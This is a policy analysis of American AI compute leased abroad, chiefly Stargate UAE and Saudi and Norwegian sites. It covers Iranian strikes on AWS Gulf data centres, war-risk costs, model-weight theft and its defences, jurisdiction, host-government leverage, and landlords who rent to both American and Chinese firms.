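Epoch AI's estimate, published in October 2026, relies mainly on customs records, which are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but a much smaller share of world compute, because it depends more on slower chips.

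The older, familiar figure of three-quarters comes from Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, which covered known clusters of AI chips in May 2025 and put China's share at 15%. The two methods differ, so the change from 75% to 72% does not mean the United States has lost ground. Its 78% share of new compute suggests that its lead is growing, despite the foreign deals.

Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the computing power of about 12 million H100s made up roughly 27% of the world total in July 2026, which implies a total of about 44 million. The smuggled chips would be a large part of China's compute but only about 1.5% of that world total.

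By the same measure, Stargate UAE would do little to change the global distribution. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to equal about 253,000 H100s, or 0.6% of the July total. The full gigawatt would equal about 2 million, or nearly 5%, but the rest of the world will keep building before it is finished. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that global AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued until January 2028, Epoch AI's estimated completion date, Stargate UAE would have less than 1% of the world total, or under 2% if growth slowed to a doubling each year.

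### Do foreign leases add compute or move it?

A lease can give its tenant more compute without adding any to the world's supply. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chip production now limits how fast companies can expand. If every chip would have been installed in a powered building anyway, a chip installed in Riyadh means one fewer somewhere else. Foreign electricity adds to the world's compute only when the chip would otherwise have sat idle or never been ordered.

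Both shortages exist in 2026, and which one matters more varies by company and by month. Foreign leases have therefore probably added even less to the world's compute than their operating capacity, which is itself small. They mainly affect who gets the chips and where the chips run.

### Which firms depend on them most?

Foreign leases matter most to smaller cloud companies and AI developers that cannot finance their own chips. Together AI's capacity is expected to triple, which implies that it has about 125 MW now. If Humain delivers the whole site, two-thirds of Together AI's capacity will be in Saudi Arabia. Luma AI is probably in a similar position, since 100 MW is a lot for a start-up.

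A 500 MW Saudi site would be useful to xAI but not essential. Colossus 2 is already almost twice that size, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 MW in 2027.

The largest companies depend much less on foreign leases. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Microsoft's planned 2,263 MW site in Wisconsin is almost ten times the size of its Narvik and Sines leases combined. A 900 MW expansion at Abilene is nearly four times their size, and Microsoft took it over after OpenAI gave it up, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

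OpenAI is harder to classify. Stargate UAE is small compared with OpenAI's plans in Ohio, but Abilene was the company's only large American site with much capacity running in 2026. An extra 200 MW from Stargate UAE in early 2027 would equal about a quarter of Abilene's current capacity.

### What would change the answer?

Chip deliveries could delay Stargate UAE even if construction goes well. Epoch AI cites reported export agreements suggesting that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The first 200 MW needs about that many. The other 800 MW would need about 260,000 Rubin-generation chips, at 3.1 kilowatts each, so a limit of 100,000 a year for the whole project would push completion into 2029. The limit would matter much less if G42 and Oracle can each buy 100,000.

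Construction could speed up or slow down in either country. A long permit freeze in Texas would make foreign sites more valuable, particularly to tenants that need power before 2028. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the Emirati plan to replace one large campus with smaller, hardened sites. That change could delay the later phases.

A binding contract for xAI's 500 MW would triple the confirmed total, and a contract for all of Stargate UAE would raise it fivefold. Neither would bring the foreign leases close to the domestic total. Getting close would take several more gigawatts, most plausibly from American hyperscalers renting the other 4 GW planned in Abu Dhabi.

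## What did the Iran war do to data centres in the Gulf?

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and by April the company's whole Bahrain cloud region was offline. In September Amazon told customers that some of their data could not be recovered. The damaged sites belonged to ordinary cloud regions that Amazon had opened in 2019 and 2022, well before the large AI leases. But the attacks made it more expensive to build in the Gulf and led Emirati officials to rethink the campus that houses Stargate UAE.

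### The strikes and the outages

The war began on 28 February, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states that host American forces. Drones hit the Amazon sites on 1 March, but Amazon's cloud business, AWS, at first said only that "objects" had struck its infrastructure in the UAE. AWS confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after it first reported a disruption, according to The Stack.

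W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reproduced that notice, in which AWS said drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and another strike had landed close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out fires caused further damage.

AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power supplies, usually within about 100 kilometres of each other. A customer with copies of its data in two zones can survive a fire or power failure in one of them. In the UAE, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones at the same time, so the usual backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

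*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. Iranian state media claimed that the facility in Bahrain had supported American military and intelligence operations. The Pentagon also buys cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Oracle, so the Guards could give the same reason for attacking almost any large American cloud company, including Oracle, one of Stargate UAE's two operators.

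Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, according to CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East*, and Amazon asked customers to keep moving their work elsewhere. In April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline. The two sides agreed a ceasefire that month. During the truce, AWS said its UAE region could not "reliably support customer applications", although some work still ran normally there. It suspended the relevant billing and expected repairs to take months, Tom's Hardware reported.

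Iran also threatened Stargate UAE in April. Its armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war.

The ceasefire collapsed in July, and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The article gives no details of the damage. Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline, so the new strikes could destroy more equipment or delay repairs but could hardly cause a new outage.

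AWS published its assessment of the losses on 15 September. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes two notices:

| Region | Lost permanently | Still under repair | Next update promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Data and resources held only in that region | Amazon gave no restart date | Early 2027 |
| UAE | Data and resources held only in one of three zones | The other two zones and shared systems | "In the coming months" |

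Customers who kept a copy of their data elsewhere did not lose it, and AWS said most had already moved. AWS also said the damage in Bahrain was more than its backup design could withstand. Amazon says it will stay in both countries.

By December the large-scale fighting had given way to a standoff, but the war was not over. Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) describes an American naval blockade of Iranian ports and an unresolved dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. In *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, Nakhoul and Irish (2026) report that former American negotiators, European officials and Gulf sources said fighting could resume before diplomacy succeeds. On 5 December, PBS News reported in *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) that there was still no end in sight.

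### Why data centres are exposed

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because its big buildings, rows of cooling equipment and high-voltage lines are visible from above. Epoch AI was tracking Stargate UAE's construction by satellite months before the Iranian video appeared.

An attacker can stop the chips without destroying them. Brookings notes that losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Transformers are slow to replace. The March strike in Bahrain disrupted the site without hitting the building directly.

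Data centres that serve foreign customers depend on undersea cables too. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Some blamed Yemen's Houthi movement, which denied responsibility. Ships' anchors can also cause such damage by accident. If a Gulf data centre lost its cable connections, it could still serve local users and might continue a training run, but it could not sell much computing to Europe.

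The Gulf had seen similar damage in 2019, when drones hit two Saudi oil-processing plants and disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production. Processing so much oil at two plants was efficient, but it also let the attackers do great damage cheaply. An AI campus has a similar weakness. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW is in two buildings. At the project's average cost of about $30 million per megawatt, each building and its equipment would cost roughly $3 billion once the chips are installed.

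### Which tenants could move their work?

Careem, a Dubai company best known for ride-hailing, moved its services to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. To do the same, a company needs a recent copy of its data outside the damaged region, software that can run elsewhere and enough available machines to run it.

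AI tenants can usually meet the first two conditions, because a developer can keep copies of a finished model in several countries and restart a training run from its last saved point. Finding spare machines is harder. Careem needed ordinary servers, which a big cloud company has in many regions. A tenant that lost 50,000 AI chips would have to look for replacements in a market where its competitors are already short of them.

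Together AI would be especially exposed once its Saudi site is finished, because an attack that shut the site would take away two-thirds of its capacity. The company could move its most important customers to the remaining machines, but it would have to turn others away or buy capacity from competitors.

A hospital or ministry that must keep its data in the country under a data-residency rule may not be allowed to use a backup abroad. It can turn to another provider in the same country, ask the regulator for an exemption or wait for repairs. In Bahrain, a customer that relied on AWS alone and had to keep its data in the country had no working zone left after April.

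Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on where data may go in an emergency. CSIS describes Saudi and Emirati proposals for "digital embassies" that would let foreign governments keep data in the Gulf under their own laws. A reverse arrangement would let an Emirati ministry keep a backup in Europe under Emirati law.

If a strike destroys a site, a tenant that installed its own chips must pay to replace them unless its insurance covers war. If the tenant rents the chips, the landlord bears that loss, but the tenant loses time and customers. AWS suspended billing, but a tenant with a five-year lease might still owe payments during an outage.

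### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after the first attacks. In September, six people familiar with the project described the changes to Reuters, and four of them said a network of data centres across the UAE would probably replace the single 5 GW campus, The Straits Times reported. Officials were also considering putting some facilities underground. Those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside the UAE's mountains, which are in the north and northeast.

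The sources also described air defences for the sites, including drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Other likely measures were blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned", but said the project's details were under continuous review for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making good progress with the UAE. These replies are compatible with Reuters' account, because two of its sources expected the first phase to continue at its original location with some added protection. Most of the proposed changes would affect later phases, about which the partners have announced few details.

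Dispersing data centres would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would require more substations, fibre links and cooling systems, and air defences in several places instead of one. The UAE attracts American firms mainly because it builds quickly, and the need for many separate grid connections could slow construction and so reduce that advantage. Inference would work well across dispersed sites, since each can answer requests independently. A training run is harder to divide between distant sites when it needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

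Amazon's experience suggests that dispersal offers limited protection. Its zones were already separate, yet Iran disabled two of the three in the UAE at once. Sites spread across a small country would all be within range of Iranian missiles and drones. Brookings also doubts that hardening would reliably protect a site against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on its power supply. Building inside a mountain may protect the chips, but they would still need electricity from outside and a way to release heat.

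### What the war adds to the cost of building

Many commercial insurance policies exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of this cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the war began, to $5 million for every $100 million insured, which implies a pre-war price of about $260,000. The new price would match the insurer's expected losses if there were a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything insured during the period of cover. Insurers also reduced how much they would cover.

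The Carnegie paper adds two war scenarios to its peacetime model, in which a 100 MW site in the UAE is worth 3.5% more than one in the United States.

| Assumption or result | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance each year, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Returns in the UAE compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

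In the paper's long-war scenario, the UAE drops from first to sixth of the ten countries. In a separate test where the only change is an eighteen-month delay, it drops to fourth. Insurance and construction costs therefore also affect the ranking, even though delay is the largest single cost in the peacetime model.

The insurance assumptions look low compared with the price quoted in the same paper. At $30 million per megawatt, a 100 MW site costs about $3 billion. Insuring all of it would cost $30 million a year at 1%, but $150 million at 5%, if that is an annual price. Over five years the difference would be $600 million, slightly more than the paper's estimate for a year's delay. An owner would probably pay less than that, because wartime prices should fall if the standoff lasts and because the chips lose value as they age. It could also insure only part of the site, but it would then bear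 more of any loss itself.

Neither scenario includes a direct hit. A new 100 MW site in the model earns nearly $200 million a month, so it would lose up to $1.2 billion in revenue if it were offline for six months, not counting the cost of repairs. Amazon's worst-hit sites were down for more than six months.

The war's length now looks more like that of the long scenario. Construction at Stargate UAE has held up better than in that scenario, since Khazna finished the first two buildings only about a quarter late. But work there was well advanced when the war began. Most of the materials and workers for the next phase have to arrive under wartime conditions, and the fighting has disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah.

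Skilled staff may be harder to replace than building materials. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% in the United States. People who moved to Abu Dhabi for a job can leave more easily than people who grew up there. Just Security also repeats the short-war estimate, but two of its authors worked on the Carnegie model, so this is not independent confirmation.

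### Why did companies keep signing deals?

Some investors pulled back. Pure Data Centre Group, a developer, paused its planned investments in the Middle East, Tech Newsday reported. Gulf investors also kept investing abroad, including MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor that put more into a Paris data-centre project during the war.

Saudi Arabia nevertheless pressed ahead with projects after the ceasefire collapsed, including Together AI's lease and the start of work at Oxagon. Humain says it has made up the time it lost to the war, according to Business Report. That is plausible because its largest projects were still at an early stage, but outsiders have no detailed construction schedule to check this against. Just Security found that Humain's executives gave few specifics about their building plans on a Saudi podcast in May.

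These deals are weak evidence that American firms think the danger has passed. Most of Together AI's chips should arrive in 2027, and the war may be over by then. Humain and its lenders would also bear much of the loss from any physical damage. Stronger evidence would be an American company spending billions of its own dollars on new Gulf sites while the war continues. Amazon has said it will replace its damaged infrastructure in the UAE, but not how much it will spend or where it will build.

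### Does American compute protect its hosts?

Before the war, some observers thought that Gulf states wanted American data centres partly for protection. If the United States depended on computers in Abu Dhabi, it would have a stronger reason to defend the city. As war approached, CSIS argued that compute would "bind Washington to the Gulf", as oil had done. A more hopeful version of this argument adds that Iran would see this and leave the region alone.

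The March strikes are strong evidence against the hope that American data centres in the Gulf would deter attacks. Iran hit Amazon the day after the war began and gave the company's American military ties as its reason. CSIS had itself listed data centres, their power supplies and undersea cables as possible targets. But the strikes were an imperfect test of deterrence, because the United States was already bombing Iran and could no longer deter it by threatening to enter a war. There was also little American AI capacity in the Gulf at the time, so nobody knows whether several gigawatts would have made Iran more cautious.

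It is harder to judge whether data centres make Washington more willing to defend their hosts. Just Security argues that the AI deals did not commit the United States to defending the Gulf, and that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are dealing with the consequences of an American-led war. But the United States already had troops and bases in the region and its own reasons to defend it, and nothing in the public record separates the influence of the data centres from that of the bases.

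Losing Stargate UAE would hurt OpenAI, but it would not threaten the American economy the way a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could. The American military is escorting ships through the strait, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil supply, and no other route could quickly replace it. Stargate UAE, once finished, would probably hold less than 2% of the world's AI compute.

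More compute in the Gulf would give Washington a stronger reason to defend the region and Iran more to gain by attacking it. Brookings warns that if hard-to-replace training clusters became concentrated abroad, the United States might have to take on new security commitments to protect them. A Gulf government might welcome those commitments, but American taxpayers would pay for them, and that cost would not appear in any lease.

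The claim that data centres create targets has better, though limited, support. Iran attacked Gulf states because they hosted American forces, and it would probably have attacked them without any data centres. But the Amazon sites gave it more targets, and in the April video it threatened an AI campus that had not yet opened. Kahn (2026) reports that Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, expects such attacks to become more common as AI becomes more important, both in the Middle East and elsewhere.

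Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra, and the air defences around the base may also help to protect the campus. But if fighting resumed, Iran would have two American targets in the same area.

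## What could go wrong with models and data hosted abroad?

An American firm that rents a data centre abroad faces serious risks besides physical attack. Someone could copy the models stored there, local officials could demand the data, or the host government could use the site as leverage in negotiations. The landlord could also rent similar machines to Chinese competitors. Leasing makes theft and seizure easier than they would be at a site the firm owned, because the landlord runs the building and often owns the chips. It makes less difference to legal demands, which a firm faces wherever it operates. The best documented of these problems is Chinese firms renting from the same landlords, and most of that renting has been lawful.

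### Theft of model weights

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi explain in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (2025) that training a leading model can cost billions of dollars, but the resulting model weights are a set of numbers that fits into a few terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a data centre's outside link, copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes. A thief who copies the weights doesn't need to understand how the developer trained the model.

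Stealing chips is less rewarding than stealing a model's weights. Brookings notes that a thief could carry off a standalone chip such as Nvidia's H100, but the owner would notice, and the chip would soon be outdated. Stolen weights can run on any number of machines, and the developer may never learn of the theft and cannot get them back. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted them online, and the copies spread beyond Meta's control. A thief can also retrain a stolen model to remove its safety restrictions.

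A site that only answers users' requests still holds the model's weights, because its machines need them to run the model. Stargate UAE could therefore expose OpenAI's models even if OpenAI never trained anything there. Together AI has less to lose in Saudi Arabia, since it mainly runs open models that anyone can download, but its customers' data and any private versions of models they have made would still be worth stealing.

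How easy a theft would be depends on who can touch the machines and who can administer them, meaning change their settings and install software. The table shows who usually has each kind of access, though contracts vary.

| Task | Hyperscaler's own site | Tenant's chips in a rented building | Chips rented from a landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling entry to the building | Hyperscaler | Landlord | Landlord |
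| Repairing servers | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Landlord |
| Administering the hardware remotely | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Usually the landlord |
| Running the AI software | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Tenant |

Narvik involves more parties than the table shows, because a separate company manages the facilities. If OpenAI uses those chips through Microsoft, it will have no contract with the landlord and will depend on the security terms Microsoft negotiated. OpenAI is better placed in Abu Dhabi, where it and Oracle will operate the cluster themselves, although a G42 subsidiary is developing the buildings.

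No theft of a leading model's weights from a leased foreign data centre has been publicly confirmed. That is weak reassurance, since few such sites have run for long and a foreign intelligence service would keep a successful theft quiet. The clearest recent case of AI espionage happened in the United States. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres for the benefit of China. Firms that keep their machines in their own data centres at home therefore still face danger from insiders. Leasing abroad adds insiders who work for another company, in a country where American investigators need the host government's help.

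### How well do the protections work?

Patel and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so that a thief who gets past one still has to beat the others. One of the simplest limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days instead of 27 minutes, which gives guards much more time to notice. But a busy site sends answers to users all day, so the limit can't be too strict, and a patient thief could hide a slow copy in the normal traffic.

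Encryption can protect weights in storage or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before using them. Confidential computing, also called encryption in use, reduces this exposure by keeping the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware. A landlord's administrator who looked at the rest of the machine would see only encrypted data.

This works only if the hardware is genuine, so the tenant checks it before sending the key that unlocks the weights. The machine produces a report of its hardware and software and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built in. If the report differs from what the tenant expects, the tenant withholds the key. With this procedure, called remote attestation, the tenant has to trust the chipmaker but needs to trust the landlord less.

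These protections are weakest against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025 a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated them on current Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The team showed that it could undermine Nvidia's version too. The attacker had to open the server, which a landlord can do, and chipmakers generally don't promise protection against someone with that access. Encryption in use is most helpful against a dishonest administrator working remotely and least helpful against a landlord, or a host government, that is willing to tamper with the machines. Cameras, tamper-evident seals and the tenant's own guards can make tampering harder to hide.

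Staff vetting addresses the risk from people who are allowed inside. Georgia Adamson, a researcher at CSIS, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that many of the Emirati data centres bar Chinese nationals. She had visited one and found its controls robust in many ways. But a nationality ban won't stop a Chinese intelligence officer from recruiting someone of another nationality, and a background check can't predict whether a technician will later take a bribe. Background checks also help little if the technician's own government applies the pressure.

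Published security levels give tenants and landlords a common standard to write into a lease. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. RAND thought the highest level would take years to reach and would need help from governments. A determined state might therefore succeed in stealing an American tenant's model weights in either Texas or Abu Dhabi, although in Texas the host government is less likely to be the thief.

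### Whose law applies to the machines?

The host country's law applies to the machines and the people who run them, no matter who owns the site. Brookings warns that governments, including close allies, may be able to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. In February 2025, for example, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users after press reports that the British government had secretly ordered the company to provide access to such data.

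Companies can challenge such orders in British courts. They have less protection in the Gulf, where governments can "override legislation overnight", Janet Egan of CNAS told The Cipher Brief.

If an American firm owns its foreign site, a government order would normally go to its local subsidiary, so the firm would know about it and could fight it or shut the machines down. Under a lease, officials could go to the landlord instead and forbid it to tell the tenant. The tenant can reduce this risk by keeping its encryption keys in the United States, so that the landlord can't decrypt the data. This again assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware.

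American law can still reach data moved abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, when they receive a valid order. Congress passed it after Microsoft spent years resisting a warrant for emails held in Ireland. An Emirati company using Oracle's services in Abu Dhabi could therefore face demands from both governments. One country's law might also require Oracle to disclose data that the other's forbids it to disclose. The act gives providers a special right to object in some of these cases, but only where the foreign country has an agreement with Washington, as Britain does.

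Some foreign customers already worry that American authorities could obtain their data. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French data to American authorities without French approval, although he said it had never happened. The same is true when Microsoft rents a site from Nscale instead of owning it, because Microsoft still controls its customers' data. If a Norwegian hospital rented directly from Nscale, American authorities would find it harder to obtain the hospital's data, but they could probably still reach it because Nscale also does business in Texas.

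### What would a data embassy change?

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that stands in one country but falls under another's jurisdiction. Estonia keeps backups of important state records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian permission. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that puts data held there for foreign customers under the law of those customers' own countries.

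Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* mentions proposals to put data in the new Gulf sites under American jurisdiction. If the UAE agreed to this for Stargate UAE, Emirati police could no longer lawfully order G42 to open OpenAI's machines, and American officials would have a clearer right to inspect them. But Stargate UAE's operators hope to serve the Emirati government, and its ministries might not want their data under American law. The site might need separate areas with different rules for different customers.

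Estonia's arrangement is a much easier case because it covers one government's backups in another member state of the European Union. Nobody has tried such an arrangement with a gigawatt of commercial computers. The host would also still control the roads, the power supply and the police, so a data embassy would be secure only as long as the host kept its promise. Legal protection also doesn't stop physical attacks, and Bahrain's law did not save the data that Amazon lost there in 2026.

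### Could a host use the site as leverage?

A host government that wanted something from Washington could delay a permit, limit a site's electricity or take control of its chips. Just Security suggested that the Gulf states might take control of the chips if they thought the United States had not kept its side of the deal, or if AI became so important that they wanted more control over it.

Delaying permits is the easiest form of pressure for a host government, because it can do so without admitting that it is making a threat. Norway has paused new data centres because of a power shortage, and nobody has presented the pause as pressure on Washington, but a tenant waiting to expand is still stuck. A firm in Texas can also lose a year to a permit freeze, but the state government is unlikely to withhold a permit to get its way in a dispute over arms sales or sanctions.

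The threat to cut power is less credible because doing so would also hurt the host. If G42 charged about as much per megawatt as Nscale charges Microsoft at Narvik, the finished Stargate UAE would bring in roughly $11 billion a year, or $30 million a day. Switching it off would also frighten the other tenants Abu Dhabi hopes to attract. A Gulf government would probably cut power only in a crisis so serious that the rent no longer mattered.

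There is no well-known case of a government seizing an American firm's AI data centre, but there are precedents in other industries. After Western sanctions forced aircraft-leasing companies to end their Russian leases in 2022, Russia kept more than 400 of their planes. In 2025 the Netherlands took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, because it feared the company would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips, which disrupted car factories, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months. Even a friendly, law-abiding host may therefore intervene, but the company's home country may be able to retaliate by withholding something the host needs.

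If a host government seized the chips, the consequences would depend heavily on who owned them. Taking them from a hyperscaler would be expropriation, and the company could seek compensation from the government or an insurer. On a state-backed campus, the landlord usually owns the chips, so the government would only have to make the landlord break the lease. The tenant would lose less money because it never bought the hardware, but it would have no claim to the machines. Just Security raised a related concern that a single national project could take over all the chips on the Abu Dhabi campus, especially if G42 owned them and American firms only rented.

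### Is the Gulf becoming another Taiwan?

Brookings compares a possible dependence on foreign data centres with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it calls the comparison imperfect. At present, the two risks are not very similar. A long interruption in Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips, would stop new supplies for everyone, including data centres in the United States. If the UAE closed Stargate UAE after it was finished, OpenAI would lose a site with probably less than 2% of the world's AI compute, and it could load its models onto machines elsewhere.

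Data centres are easier to replace than leading chips. A new data centre takes about two years to build in the United States, and many companies know how to build one, whereas very few can make leading chips. The difference is smaller for a single company such as Together AI, which could soon have two-thirds of its capacity in Saudi Arabia and would struggle to replace it.

It would also fit better if the largest training clusters moved abroad. In May 2025 an unnamed American official said the most powerful training site in 2029 could be in the UAE, according to Just Security. That now looks unlikely. Amazon's site in Indiana already has more than 1 GW running, OpenAI has leased a far larger campus in Ohio, and Emirati officials are considering splitting up their own campus.

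Washington's leverage comes from its control over the supply of chips. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) points out that compute is easier to control than technical knowledge because it is physical and has a narrow supply chain. This control is strongest before delivery because once the chips have left, Adamson told The Cipher Brief, "you really are not getting them back anytime soon".

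But a host that kept the chips would soon fall behind without new ones. Suppose it seized 2% of the world's AI compute and Washington stopped all further exports. If global compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the host's share would fall to about 0.6% after one year and below 0.2% after two. If global compute only doubled each year, the share would still fall to 0.5% after two years. The host would also struggle to get spare parts and software updates. A host therefore has the most leverage in a short crisis, when its tenants need the machines immediately, but Washington has more leverage if the dispute lasts for years.

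Using that power too often could weaken it. Egan warns that partners who worry about depending on American technology may look for alternatives. China had little to offer them in 2025. According to Just Security, Malaysia's plan for the first Huawei AI chips outside China involved only 3,000 chips, while the United States was reportedly prepared to let the UAE buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. China's production has grown since, but its own developers are still short of good chips.

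### G42's past links with Huawei

American concern about G42 began well before Stargate UAE. The company had used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology group under American sanctions, and had invested in Chinese firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In 2023 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies feared G42 could pass advanced American technology to China.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said late that year that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. By early 2024, G42 said it had also sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Senior American officials publicly supported the deal. According to Just Security, the negotiations focused on security commitments and progress that the Americans could verify.

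No public evidence shows that G42 has passed restricted American AI chips to China. Officials can check that it has removed its Huawei equipment, but they can't easily check whether its staff or owners still have informal contacts in China. Abu Dhabi has good reason to stay friendly with Beijing, since China is the largest trading partner of both the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

Patel and colleagues think the worry about diversion is overplayed, because American companies or firms closely linked to them will run most of the capacity. Under the terms reported in May 2025, G42 could keep 20% of the 500,000 chips a year for its own use. Its share would be up to 100,000 chips, slightly more than Microsoft has leased from Nscale at Narvik and Sines together. American operators would reduce the risk for the other 80%, but G42's share is large enough to need close supervision.

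### Landlords with American and Chinese tenants

Nscale is the clearest example of a landlord that serves both American and Chinese companies. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, cites a Financial Times report that Nscale's largest customer in 2025 was Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. Spring provided about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in revenue. A loan document shows that Spring's contract covered 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Glomfjord, a Norwegian site that Nscale runs separately from Narvik. The Financial Times described the arrangement as legal.

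The relationship has since grown. On 1 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nscale had about $3 billion of leases with Chinese companies. They include 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for Tencent in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). ByteDance's leases are in Norway and Iceland. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) adds that the deals are at different stages, so the $3 billion may include machines that are not yet running.

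American customers matter far more to Nscale's future. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the $103.4 billion value of its contracts, EconoTimes reported in October, while $3 billion would be less than 3%. But most of the American capacity doesn't exist yet, and Nscale's biggest customer, which it did not name, still provided 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million.

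Microsoft depends heavily on Nscale too. By November 2025 it had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds, including about $23 billion to Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025).

There is no public evidence that ByteDance has seen Microsoft's data, and the two companies' known Norwegian sites are in different towns. The remaining risk comes from what a landlord's sites share, such as administrators and management software. A flaw in shared software could expose several tenants. That can happen at any cloud company, including Microsoft, but a hyperscaler that owns its foreign site can at least choose its administrators and see who its other customers are.

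Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners in November to keep Chinese customers to 49% of their capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*. Nscale would find this limit hard to ignore, because Nvidia supplies its chips and owns more than 5% of its shares, as 杨 (2026) reported in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*. But the limit may not affect Nscale much, because ByteDance's 2,304 chips at Glomfjord were about 9% of the 25,000 that Nscale had active at the end of August. ByteDance's chips in Iceland would raise that share.

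American firms have also sought to rent computing power abroad to Chinese companies. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia from Oracle, under a five-year contract worth an estimated $7 billion. In November the newspaper reported that Oracle had cancelled the contract under pressure from the Trump administration. Reuters could not verify the cancellation, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had urged Tencent to support Chinese chipmakers, so American pressure may not have been the only reason for the cancellation.

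Oracle is also one of Stargate UAE's two operators. Having an American operator makes it easier for Washington to object to a customer, but doesn't guarantee that the operator will turn Chinese customers away on its own initiative.
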